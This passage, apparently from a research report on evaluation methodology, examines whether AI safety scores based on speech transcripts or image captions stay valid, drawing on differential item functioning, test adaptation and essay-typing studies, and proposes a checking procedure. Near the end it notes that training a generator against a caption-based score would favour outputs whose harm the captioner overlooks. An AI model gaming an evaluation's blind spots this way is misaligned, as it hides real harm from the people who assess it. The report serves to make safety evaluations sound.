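In the accent example, the raters heard the replies, so transcription errors couldn't affect how the tester matched the replies. Exam designers rarely have an independent standard like this. Zieky explains that ETS usually matches people by their scores on the test itself, and he acknowledges the concern that this is circular because those scores may include the biased questions.

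Matching on the text-based score would hide any bias shared by every question, because when two groups have the same total score, their differences on individual questions must add up to zero. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no questions, and the score is the number of yes answers. Transcripts of the focal accent lower the average answer to each question by 0.2, so replies that should score 6 score 4. Matching then compares them with replies in the reference accent that deserve a 4. The two groups have the same average on every question, so the analysis finds no DIF, although every score in the focal accent is about two points too low.

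When a bias affects only some of the questions, matching on the total score makes it look smaller than it is and makes the other questions look biased in the opposite direction. If transcripts lower four of the ten questions by 0.5 each, the total falls by 2, so matching compares these replies with milder ones in the reference accent. If severity affects all ten questions equally, those milder replies score 0.2 lower on each question. The four biased questions then appear only 0.3 too low, and the other six appear 0.2 too high.

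ETS reduces this problem with purification, also called refinement. It runs a first analysis, removes questions with high DIF from the matching score, and repeats the analysis. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction but can worsen detection when DIF in the two directions balances out. She recommends purification when the pattern is unknown. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also reject the common assumption that purification always helps. It can't help if transcripts lower scores on every question, because no unaffected questions are left to match on.

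Choosing anchor items, the unaffected questions used to put two sets of scores on one scale, is similarly difficult. Questions about the words of a reply are good anchors for comparing accurate transcripts with audio, but poor ones for comparing accents, because speech recognition errors change the words. Reference ratings avoid the need to find unaffected questions.

The ratings used to match outputs should measure the same harm as the question under test. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on total score mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question may show DIF. Likewise, if a rubric mostly concerns violence, two outputs with the same total may differ widely in how deceptive they are.

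Stewart and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They found 13 items with DIF when they matched on the overall HarmBench score, but only one when they matched separately within direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text. Reproducing copyrighted text probably depends on what a model has memorised as well as on its willingness to refuse, so the overall score mixes different behaviours. But the narrower scores came from the same items being tested, so matching on them may have hidden real differences between the developers, and the drop from 13 to 1 doesn't show which explanation is right.

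Matching can also be too coarse. If most of the severe replies in the focal accent are just above the boundary between mild and severe, the judge may have good reason to flag fewer of them. *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure* (2015) calls matching on every score point thin matching and matching on a few broad ranges thick matching. It describes earlier evidence on how the choice affects accuracy as inconclusive. With reference ratings on a five-point scale, a tester can match on each point if each has enough outputs.

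Raters may hear one accent as more threatening than another, and matching on their ratings would then build that prejudice into the comparison. A tester can check for this by having synthetic voices read the same script in both accents. Because the words are identical, a difference in flags from transcripts must come from the recogniser or from variation in the judge's verdicts.

### The same outputs scored twice

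To find out which harm categories change after conversion, a tester can compare each output's direct verdict with its text-based one. McNemar's test uses only the outputs whose verdicts differ:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of outputs that the judge flags only under direct scoring, and c is the number it flags only from text. If the changes were equally likely in both directions, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5 percent of the time. The table shows hypothetical results for three categories of 200 outputs each.

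| Harm category | Flagged both ways | Direct only (b) | Text only (c) | Neither | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 80 | 7 | 5 | 108 | 0.3 |
| Threatening voice | 60 | 30 | 6 | 104 | 16.0 |
| Sexual content | 50 | 20 | 20 | 110 | 0 |

Conversion lowers the failure rate for threatening voices from 45 to 33 percent, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It makes almost no difference for dangerous instructions. The failure rate for sexual content is 35 percent with or without conversion, but 40 of the 200 verdicts changed. These changes cancel out, so the test does not detect them. The tester should therefore publish the number of verdicts that changed in each direction (b and c) as well as the test result.

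McNemar's test is a special case of the Mantel–Haenszel method in which each output has its own row. The odds ratio becomes b/c, which is 5 for threatening voices. Each output is compared with itself, so the tester doesn't need reference ratings to match outputs by severity within a category.

Comparing categories is harder because the test doesn't adjust for differences in severity between them. If conversion lowers every score by half a point, it changes the verdicts only on outputs just above the cut-off. A category with many such outputs will seem more affected than one whose outputs are mostly extreme. To compare categories fairly, a tester can use a logistic regression that includes the reference rating, the scoring method, the category, and the interaction between method and category. The model also has to account for the correlation between the two verdicts on each output.

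The test doesn't show which verdicts are right, either. The 30 threatening voices that the judge flagged only under direct scoring could be harms that the transcripts removed or false alarms from the audio. A tester needs reference ratings to tell which.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar paired design to compare languages. Nine language models answered 157 questionnaire items five times each in Chinese and in English. The researchers compared scores on each item across languages and used McNemar-type tests to find items that the models answered in one language but not the other.

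They point out that these tests aren't conventional DIF because they don't adjust for an underlying trait. The lack of adjustment matters more for their comparison of Chinese and English than for transcripts, because a model may really have different tendencies in the two languages, whereas transcribing a recording doesn't change how harmful the recording is. The study is about how models respond to text, so it is indirect evidence about scoring outputs.

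After up to five attempts per item, the models gave no valid answer to 17.16 percent of the English items and 9.48 percent of the Chinese ones. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.06 and 6.45 percent. Shao and colleagues compared scores only when an item had valid answers in both languages, and analysed the missing answers separately. A tester could treat a captioner's refusals the same way. If the captioner refuses to describe violent pictures of children more often than violent pictures of adults, discarding the refusals would hide that difference.

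There are 45 pairs of answers per item in this study, but they come from only nine models, so they aren't 45 independent observations.

### Translated test questions

Translating a test question, like captioning an output for a safety score, is supposed to change the form but preserve what is measured. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested how well translation does this for two sets of questions. More than 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general knowledge questions in seven. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones) separately for each language.

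Dhar and colleagues avoided classical DIF because it requires matching test-takers on ability, and a language model's ability depends on the language. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly in English and 50 percent in Swahili. It isn't clear whether its Swahili answers should be compared with the English answers of a model that scores 80 percent in English or one that scores 50 percent. They therefore mainly checked whether questions kept the same order of difficulty across languages.

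On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.544 for the difficulty of the mathematics problems in the simplest model, but only 0.185 for their discrimination in the first model that included it. If captioning has a similar effect, a rubric question might stay about as easy to answer yes to but become much worse at separating mild from severe outputs.

The researchers also tested individual questions for DIF using anchor items, which don't require matching on ability. As anchors, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable across languages, and these put each language on the same scale as English. They then checked whether the remaining questions had become harder or easier relative to the anchors. On average, 48.3 percent of mathematics problems and 31.8 percent of general knowledge questions had shifted significantly. For general knowledge, the share ranged from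 21 percent in Spanish to 69 percent in Swahili.

Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points for questions with significant DIF. Dhar and colleagues conclude that particular questions, rather than whole languages, cause much of the problem, and that retranslating or removing those questions could help.

Questions can keep a similar order of difficulty and still shift a lot. The order stayed more similar across languages for science and medical questions than for other subjects, but science, technology and mathematics questions had the highest share with significant DIF, at 45.1 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for the humanities.

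The anchor method treats any shift that the anchors share as an overall difference between languages and removes it before testing the other questions. This makes sense when models really are weaker in Swahili. But if captions lower every harm score by half a point, the shared shift is the error the tester needs to find, so anchors alone can't replace reference ratings.

### Unequal transcripts and captions

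Speech recognisers have long made more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes a 2020 study that tested five commercial recognisers on thousands of speech samples averaging 15 seconds. The recognisers got at least half the words wrong in more than 20 percent of the samples from Black speakers and in fewer than 2 percent of those from white speakers. Allison Koenecke, one of the researchers, suspected that the companies had trained the recognisers mostly on the speech of white Americans.

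A gap of that size could change safety scores considerably. Suppose two voices each produce harmful replies 10 percent of the time, and the judge finds all the harm in readable transcripts but none in transcripts with half the words wrong. If 2 percent of the first voice's transcripts and 20 percent of the second's had half the words wrong, the reported failure rates would be 9.8 and 8 percent, and the second voice would look safer only because the recogniser transcribed it less accurately.

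The 2020 recognisers are out of date, so current gaps may be smaller. The samples also came from people, while a model's synthetic voice is usually clearer and has less background noise. Scott (2023) later studied the problem in *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*, examining how four major commercial recognisers transcribed speakers of four ethnic backgrounds in the Pacific Northwest. Scott notes that earlier studies had linked errors to features of pronunciation that vary between social groups.

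Grammar can matter as well as pronunciation. In African American English, "He be calling her" means he calls her regularly. If a recogniser writes "He called her", a judge could mistake a report of repeated harassment for one of a single phone call.

Recognition errors can also make a group look more harmful. Whisper's transcripts contained made-up text, some of it violent, more often when recordings had long pauses, so a voice designed to speak slowly might get a worse safety score than a fast one even if both say the same things.

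Captions can mention some traits of people more reliably than others. In the meme experiment by Cao, Hee and colleagues, targeted questions helped little with memes about women, perhaps because general captions already mention whether someone is a woman. If those captions mention religion or nationality less reliably, a text judge will find attacks on women more easily than attacks on Muslims or immigrants.

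But mentioning a group can also bias the judge, as with the harmless meme about Islam that the classifier flagged in the same experiment. A captioner's choice of verb could have a similar effect. If the captioner describes one teenager as "waiting by a car" and another in the same pose as "loitering near a car", the judge may treat only the second picture as suggesting a crime.

A tester can separate the converter's errors from the judge's by replacing some of the transcripts or captions with accurate ones written by people. If the gap between groups disappears, the converter caused it. If it remains, the tester can change only the group named in the text, for example from "a Muslim man" to "a Christian man", and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

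### When a difference reflects real harm

A difference between matched groups isn't always bias. Zieky's example is a question about breast cancer in a licensing exam for nurses. Women may find it easier than men with the same overall score, but the question is fair if every nurse needs to know the answer. It might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Fairness depends on what the question is supposed to measure, so it can't be judged from a statistic alone.

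Pictures can differ in the same way. The words "Go back home" are probably a joke about the weather above a skier in a blizzard, but probably an attack on religion or origin above a woman in a headscarf on a city street. A judge asked "Does this attack people for their religion?" should flag more pictures of the second kind, even when overall severity is the same. Telling the captioner never to mention religious clothing might make the flag rates equal, but only by hiding the attack from the judge.

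The tester can check such a difference by having trained raters look at the pictures and answer the same question as the judge. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 100 pictures of women in headscarves and 10 of 100 comparable pictures of other women. If the raters flag 62 and 9, the difference is mostly real. If they flag 30 and 9, the text-based score exaggerates it, perhaps because the word "headscarf" itself makes the judge more likely to flag a caption.

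## What educational and psychological testing has learned about changing the medium

DIF statistics can show that a change to a test went wrong, but only after people have taken the changed test. Testing organisations also have rules for making such changes and experimental evidence about their effects. They translate exams, print them in braille, read questions aloud and type out handwritten answers, and each time they have to decide whether the new scores mean the same as the old ones. Psychologists call this work test adaptation.

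Captioning an output is most like typing up a finished handwritten essay before marking it, because the change affects only what the marker sees.

### Rules for adapting a test

The main rules for translated tests are the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017). Of the 18 guidelines, three cover what to settle before starting, five developing the new version, four confirming that it works, and six administration, scoring and documentation. Before translating, developers have to check that the construct means much the same thing to both populations.

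Fons van de Vijver, a cross-cultural psychologist, divided the possible faults into construct bias, method bias and item bias. Construct bias means that the test doesn't cover the same thing in both groups. A questionnaire on being a good son or daughter might cover only love and respect, and so miss part of the idea in a country where it includes supporting one's parents in old age. Method bias comes from how people take or answer the test, and usually affects many questions at once. For example, people who have never seen a multiple-choice exam may do badly on all of it. Item bias, which DIF statistics are meant to detect, is a fault in a single question.

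The best-known check on a translation is back-translation. One translator translates the test into the new language, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates it back, and the developer compares the result with the original. This catches gross errors but can miss subtle ones. Ronald Hambleton, a testing specialist who worked on the guidelines, gave the example of a science question about where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish word for "webbed feet" literally means "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. A back-translator would correctly write "webbed feet", so the developer would see nothing wrong.

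A skilled back-translator can also repair a bad translation by guessing what the original must have been. The same thing could happen if a tester checked a caption by having an image generator redraw the picture from it. Suppose the picture shows a man in a hospital bed with a drip in his arm, and the caption is "A man in a hospital bed." The generator will probably draw a drip because hospital pictures often have one. The two pictures would then match even though the drip isn't in the caption.

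### Accommodations and modifications

The American reference work on changing a test for people with disabilities is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations of education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). In *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a briefing on the current edition, Camara (2014) traces the series to 1954 and notes that the US Supreme Court has cited it.

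The *Standards* distinguish accommodations from modifications. An accommodation does "not alter the assessed construct" (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025, *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*). Scores from accommodated tests should be comparable enough to pool with everyone else's. Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee for the 2014 edition, explained at the briefing that a modification changes the construct, so the scores may not be comparable.

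Whether a change preserves what a test measures depends on the test. Lovett's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) distinguishes target skills, which the test is meant to measure, from access skills, which people need in order to take it. Somebody can read a history exam aloud to a student with severe sight loss, because the target is knowledge of history and seeing the page is only an access skill. But in a test of how well children read printed words, the person reading aloud would be doing the reading that the test is meant to measure.

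Testing programmes often can't tell in advance which kind of change they are making. Lovett uses "accommodation" for both kinds, because whether scores stay comparable is "always an empirical question". *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments* similarly recommends classifying changes by evidence of reliability and validity, not by whether they alter the test itself or the conditions in which people take it. A tester who treats captioning as only a change of format is assuming that scores stay comparable, and needs the same kind of evidence to support that assumption.

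### Essays typed out before marking

In the early 1990s, Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS tested whether typing changes an essay's score (Education Week, 1994). On a pilot test for prospective teachers, 32 students each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Professional typists typed the handwritten essays and were told not to correct spelling or grammar. Other copyists wrote the typed essays by hand, and raters scored the converted versions mixed in with the originals.

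*Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992), an ETS report, found that essays got higher average scores in handwriting than in type, whichever way the student had originally written them. Earlier studies had found that neat handwriting gets better marks than messy handwriting, which might have suggested that typed essays would do best. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new raters and revised training, the gap shrank by about 25 percent. They thought the gap would rarely affect who got certified, but still advised ETS to monitor it during live marking.

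Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, repeated the typing half of the experiment with schoolchildren's essays. Two raters marked each version, for a combined score between 4 and 20. No rater saw the same essay twice, and every pair marked essays in all three formats.

| School grade | Essays | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced |
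|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 60 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

The loss in grade 8 is almost nine tenths of a standard deviation, which is large for a change that left the words alone. Two people compared the typed versions with the originals, and a further check of ten essays found three errors in 3,524 words. That word error rate, below 0.1 percent, is far lower than that of the Whisper transcripts in *LALM-as-a-Judge*. Even an accurate transcript can change the score, because the person reading it may apply a different standard.

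One reason is that mistakes are easier to see in type. Two readers marked the errors in another 30 presentations of grade 8 essays, each reader seeing half in type and half in handwriting. They noticed an average of 8.23 spelling errors in typed essays and 4.69 in handwritten ones, so for spelling, the lower mark given to typed essays may be more accurate. But raters also said that they expected more polish from typed work, and some felt closer to a student whose handwriting they could see, neither of which has anything to do with how well the student writes.

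In a second study, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) tried to separate these explanations. They took 60 new grade 8 essays and prepared four versions of each. Eight raters had only the usual training, and four others also learned about the effect of typing.

| What the raters saw | Usual training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Original handwriting | 15.30 | 15.07 |
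| Plain type | 14.02 | 15.22 |
| Plain type, spelling corrected | 14.83 | Not tested |
| Type in a handwriting-style font | 15.75 | Not tested |

Correcting the spelling closed more than half of the gap, and changing the font without correcting any mistakes closed all of it. Changing the font doesn't improve an essay, so at least part of the original gap must have been construct-irrelevant.

The extra training also removed the gap. Raters read about the earlier research, compared essays in both formats, marked four of them both ways and discussed the differences. But they didn't agree with each other any more often. Two raters gave the same total to 27 percent of the handwritten essays with the extra training, and to 47 percent without it. Only four raters had the extra training, so this difference may be due to chance.

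In Wolfe, Bolton and Feltovich's *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays from a Standardized Writing Assessment*, 18 people marked original and transcribed essays. The transcribed essays got lower scores whether the student had typed or handwritten the original. Typing up a handwritten essay therefore lowered its mark, as it did at ETS, but copying out a typed essay by hand also lowered its mark, whereas at ETS it raised it. A tester can't safely assume that a conversion will shift scores in the same direction as it did in someone else's study.

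Some changes of medium seem harmless. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores* (Powers and Farnum, 1997) again found a slight advantage for handwriting, but no difference between essays displayed on a screen and on paper. Typing can even make marking fairer by removing bad handwriting, which had the largest of the presentation effects reviewed in *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011). Exam boards now mostly address the problem through training. Cambridge Assessment's *Handwriting versus typing exam scripts* recommends warning markers that presentation may bias them.

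A tester could easily give a language-model judge a similar instruction, for example that it is reading a transcript of speech and that missing punctuation isn't a sign of confusion. The tester would have to measure whether the judge responds to the warning as the teachers did.

### Speaking tests

Most research on marking speech compares live performances with recordings, not recordings with transcripts. In *An investigation into double-marking methods*, Nakatsuhara (2017) had six examiners rate 36 people taking the IELTS Speaking Test, an English exam, under live, audio and video conditions. *Comparing rating modes*, a paper on the same study, reports that audio ratings were lower than live and video ratings on every criterion. Audio keeps every word and the whole voice, so losing sight of the speaker was enough to lower the marks.

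The closest thing to a test of transcripts comes from research on hiring. In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley used short pitches in which candidates explained why somebody should hire them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Sound of Employability*, 18 business students recorded the pitches, and 162 volunteers and 39 professional recruiters watched them, listened to them or read transcripts. People who heard a pitch thought the candidate was more intelligent, and were more interested in hiring them, than people who read it. Adding video to the sound made no apparent difference.

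The experiment doesn't show which group judged the candidates correctly. The voice may have revealed real intelligence that the transcript lost, or it may have made ordinary candidates sound clever. In a test of intelligence, the second effect would be an error. But a safety score that covers a voice assistant's effect on listeners has to include the impression it makes, even if that impression is undeserved.

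Automated grading of spoken English offers a better example of how to handle the loss. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Bannò and colleagues in which a language model reads a transcript along with descriptions of what speakers can do at each level. Its overall scores had a correlation of about 0.76. Its developers left out the fluency cues that depend on sound, since a transcript doesn't contain them. This limits the claim to grammar and vocabulary, which makes it easier to defend than a claim about speaking ability as a whole.

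Giving the grader the audio was not enough on its own. Without training for the task, the audio model Qwen2-Audio had a correlation of 0.053 on fluency, close to chance, and it tended to score too high. A fine-tuned version reached correlations of up to 0.85 on the fluency of single sentences.

Automatic graders may also be less reliable for some speakers. *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments for Test Takers* compared human scores with those from SpeechRater, ETS's automatic grader, for people with documented or suspected speech impairments. Each person answered six questions from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Human and automatic scores diverged for speakers who had documented speech or hearing impairments and received accommodations. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that automatic scores should be checked separately for speakers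 with unusual voices.

### Questions read aloud or described

Converting the question raises a different danger, because the person converting it may also do part of the task. In 1994 the testing specialist S. E. Phillips proposed five questions for deciding whether to allow a change. Lovett's updated questions are whether the change alters the test's statistical properties, whether it interferes with the target skills, whether students without disabilities would benefit too, whether the student could adapt to the standard conditions, and whether the process for deciding is reliable.

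The third question has produced much of the research. Large print probably removes an obstacle if it helps only people with poor sight, while a calculator that helps everyone in an arithmetic test probably does some of the arithmetic. Researchers at first expected a proper accommodation to help only students with disabilities. Rodriguez and Thurlow explain that a looser standard, the interaction hypothesis, later replaced this one. It allows everyone's score to rise as long as students with disabilities gain more.

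A 2014 meta-analysis by Heather Buzick and Elizabeth Stone found that reading tests aloud raised reading scores for students with and without disabilities, though more for those with them. Average gains in mathematics were small for both groups. The reading results satisfy the interaction hypothesis, but they could also arise if the person reading aloud were doing some of the reading for every student, so test designers still have to decide which skill they mean to measure. Reading aloud may be acceptable in a test of how well a child understands a story, but in a test of how well the child recognises printed words, it removes the skill being tested.

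Braille has the opposite pattern, since it preserves the words of a question fairly well but not its diagrams. In the 1980s, researchers compared special editions of American admissions tests, including braille, large-type and extended-time versions, with the ordinary ones. They checked whether the scores were equally reliable and predicted later results equally well, and whether individual questions worked differently. Randy Bennett and colleagues at ETS found differential item functioning (DIF) for blind students in some mathematics questions in the SAT's braille edition.

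Describing a figure in words takes even more judgement. Suppose a geography exam has a bar chart of monthly rainfall and asks in which month the rainfall dropped most sharply. The description "Rainfall falls steeply in June" gives away the answer, while "A bar chart of rainfall by month" leaves out the data needed to find it. A list of all twelve values gives the student a fair chance of finding the answer, but requires eleven subtractions instead of a glance at the bars. That is fine if the question is meant to test using climate data, but not if it is meant to test reading charts.

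### Writing instructions for a captioner

The describer can't choose between those three versions without knowing which skill the question is meant to test, so the exam's designers have to define that skill first. Subject experts can then mark which features of the chart matter for it, here the heights of the bars and the names of the months but not the colours. These decisions go into written guidelines, which might tell describers to give values in order and never to name a trend. A pilot then checks whether blind students can use the descriptions. The statistical tests come last, once there are enough answers to compare.

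The same order makes sense for captions because a captioner also has to choose what to describe. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an image generator's adverts make gambling attractive to teenagers. Counsellors who work with young gamblers might pick out the apparent age of the people, their expressions, and whether anyone in the picture is losing. The tester would then instruct the captioner to describe those features without using words such as "glamorous", which give away the answer just as "falls steeply in June" does.

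A small pilot might then show that the captioner describes everyone between 14 and 30 as "a young person", and the tester could correct the instructions before captioning thousands of adverts. The statistical tests alone might show that the scores for this harm were wrong, but somebody would still have to read the captions to find out why.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A student's test score is supposed to measure something lasting about the student, and adaptations are meant to give students a fair chance to show what they can do. A blind student may have no other way to take a geography exam, so an imperfect description of a picture is better than none. A safety score describes a model's outputs, and captioning gives the judge, not the model under test, access to them. The model has no claim to a fair chance that would justify a doubtful conversion, and the tester can usually have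 someone look at the picture instead.

The direction of error is also less predictable with captioning. Lovett notes that disability-related obstacles typically lower test scores, so removing them should usually raise scores. Captioning errors can raise or lower a harm score, so no particular change in the average shows that the conversion worked.

Human describers and typists make mistakes too, but a printed braille edition stays the same until someone prints a new one. A company can replace a captioning model overnight without changing its name, and the new version will make different mistakes, so each version is in effect a new adaptation. Whisper's 2023 update would have changed some safety scores even if the voice models had stayed the same. Lauress Wise, Plake's co-chair, said at the 2014 briefing that developers should gather evidence of validity before a test's first use and keep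 gathering it afterwards.

The *Standards* predate this problem. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025) reports that members of NCME, one of the three sponsoring bodies, recommended that the next edition address AI and automation.

The largest difference is that a developer can train a model against the score. Students prepare for exams too, and Rodriguez and Thurlow count practising on live questions among the worst abuses, because the results no longer show what the students know. But a student sits an exam only a few times. A developer can have a generator produce millions of pictures and reward it whenever the caption-based score is low, which favours pictures whose harm the captioner overlooks.

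The typing effect in Russell and Tao's studies was an accidental result of how people read. The children weren't trying to write essays that would look better in type, so a sample of ordinary essays was enough to measure the effect. A captioner's blind spots may also be accidental at first, but a sample collected before training can't show how often the trained model will exploit them.

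## A procedure for checking a caption-based safety evaluation

There seems to be no agreed way to check a safety score that comes from captions or transcripts. The procedure proposed below combines methods that psychologists, medical researchers and AI evaluators already use separately.

1. State the claim that the score has to support.
2. List the features that bear on each harm.
3. Draw outputs by harm category, severity and generator.
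4. Have people rate the outputs, some from the originals and some from the text alone.
5. Score the same outputs with a text-based judge and a direct judge.
6. Compare the results.
7. Decide which claims the text-based score can support, and fix or drop the rest.
8. Repeat the check when the converter, the judge or the generator changes.

Suppose a company makes a companion app that talks to its users. It wants to replace the app with a new version, and it scores the replies of both versions from transcripts.

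### The claim and the features

The company would like to say that the new version is safe. To make that claim testable, it has to specify the harm, the listener and the standard. For example, it could claim that, in a fixed set of conversations, the new version's spoken replies harm the adults who hear them no more often than the old version's do. The two harms it is worried about are dangerous advice about medicines and hostility towards the user.

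The tester then lists what makes a reply harmful, ideally with a pharmacist and somebody who has worked with victims of controlling partners. For dangerous advice, the list includes the medicine, the dose, the timing and small words such as "not". For hostility, it includes insults, threats, a cold tone, a sigh or a long silence before an answer. Unless the speech recogniser makes a mistake, a transcript should contain everything on the list for dangerous advice, but it leaves out the tone, the sigh and the silence. Before anyone rates a reply, the tester can therefore use the list to predict where scores based on transcripts are likely to be wrong.

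### Drawing the outputs

The tester needs a random sample of replies to estimate failure rates, and a targeted sample with enough harmful replies to find out what the judge misses. The targeted sample might have 50 mild, 50 severe and 100 harmless replies for each harm and each version, or 800 in all. The tester shouldn't use the text-based judge to pick the harmful replies, because that would leave out harmful replies whose transcripts look harmless.

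How a tester samples outputs can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers checked a language-model judge of written answers by labelling 100 answers it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. They agreed with the judge on 93 percent, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had called an unsafe answer safe. The paper concludes that its reported failure rates are slightly too low. But if such a judge called only 10 percent of a model's answers unsafe, and 13 percent of those it called safe were actually unsafe, the true rate would be about 22 percent. A tester who samples equal numbers from the two groups has to reweight them to match their actual proportions before calculating a rate.

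### Collecting the ratings

Three groups of people take part. A reference panel listens to the replies and decides which are harmful. A second group also listens, so that the tester can see how well ordinary listeners match the panel. The third group only reads the transcripts. None of them should see the automatic judges' verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people's labels towards it.

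Averaging the scores of several raters cancels out much of their disagreement. If the scores of two raters correlate at 0.4, the average of five raters correlates at about 0.77 with the average of another five. The extra raters help most with mild harm. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, raters recognised 90 percent of unsafe dialogues at the mildest of five levels and all of those at the third level and above. A tester could therefore use five raters for replies that seem mild and two for those that seem severe, which also means fewer people hear the worst material.

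People who read the text first can warn the listeners about what is coming. Blurring the worst parts of pictures would also protect raters, but they would no longer be judging what a user would see. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to possess, so an ordinary tester can't collect reference ratings for it and shouldn't claim to have validated a score for it.

### Crossing the medium with the judge

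The tester now has results from people and models given the recordings, and from people and models given the transcripts. The table shows hypothetical percentages of the harmful replies in the targeted sample that each of the four groups found.

| Judge and medium | Dangerous advice | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| People, recording | 95 | 90 |
| People, transcript | 93 | 40 |
| Model, recording | 85 | 60 |
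| Model, transcript | 90 | 35 |

People found 50 points less of the hostility when they read transcripts of the replies than when they heard the recordings, which gives an estimate of the conversion loss. The model found only 5 points less than people did from the same transcripts, so a better text-based judge would hardly help. A better audio judge might help, because the model found 30 points less than people when both had the recordings. For dangerous advice, people found only 2 points less from transcripts than from recordings, and the model did better with transcripts.

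If the tester had compared only the two models, conversion would have appeared to cause a 25-point loss for hostility, half the loss that people showed. The audio judge misses much of the information in the voice, so its results drop less when the voice is removed.

The tester also has to compare how many harmless replies each group flagged, since a judge that flagged everything would score 100 in every row. People may apply a different standard to text, as teachers did with typed essays, so part of the 50-point drop could come from the readers instead of the transcripts.

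### Pairs that differ in one feature

A simpler test needs almost no statistics. The tester has a voice synthesiser speak 40 sentences, such as "You can always talk to me later", once warmly and once coldly. Suppose listeners call 34 of the cold versions and 2 of the warm ones hostile. If the transcripts of each pair are identical, no judge that reads only the transcripts can tell the two versions apart. *LALM-as-a-Judge* used pairs like these as a control, and its text-only judge showed an effect of exactly zero.

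The recogniser may transcribe the two versions differently, or the judge may score the same text differently on two runs, so the tester should compare the transcripts and repeat the scoring before drawing conclusions from a difference in scores. Listeners also have to confirm that they can hear the intended tones. Miller and colleagues first used recordings of human actors, but switched to synthetic speech because the actors often failed to make the emotion clear. For an image generator, a pair might show the same wound from across a room and from a few inches away.

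The pairs prove that the score has a blind spot, but they don't show how often it matters. If the new version almost never speaks coldly, the blind spot will have little effect on its failure rate. The tester should therefore leave the pairs out when calculating that rate.

### Can a model replace a listener?

In the past two years, evaluators have developed better ways to compare model judges with people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can replace one human rater. It takes three people's ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. It measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and it allows disagreement to grow by at most 10 percent. If the people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, which may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56. The model passes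 if agreement stays within that limit in at least 95 percent of random resamples.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough to run the test. One image dataset had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

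Those models received the originals. The company's tester could run the same test on the judge that reads transcripts, using listeners' ratings, to see whether the judge can replace a person who listens to the replies.

The test is of little use when people barely agree with each other, and Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement is below 0.2. Agreement was 0.05 or less in both of their audio datasets and in their video dataset, so their results are little evidence about judges of sound and video. But these datasets concerned the quality of generated speech and video, and people may agree much more about harm. The five raters in *LALM-as-a-Judge* had an agreement of 0.85 on whether a dialogue was safe.

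A model can also pass the test by matching the majority of raters, even if it disagrees with a minority. For example, people who have lived with an abuser may hear a threat that other listeners miss. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of raters.

Percent agreement can be very misleading here. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge written answers and their translations. On questions in areas such as financial advice, one judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7 percent of the time. Its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Most of the judges were more consistent about the safety of answers to violent or criminal requests. The tester should therefore report both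 percent agreement and chance-corrected agreement, separately for each harm.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two scores can agree because they measure the same harm or because they use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way to separate these explanations. It requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Here the traits are the two harms, and the methods are the text-based judge and the listeners. The table shows hypothetical correlations between the four sets of scores.

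| | Text-based: advice | Text-based: hostility | Listeners: advice | Listeners: hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
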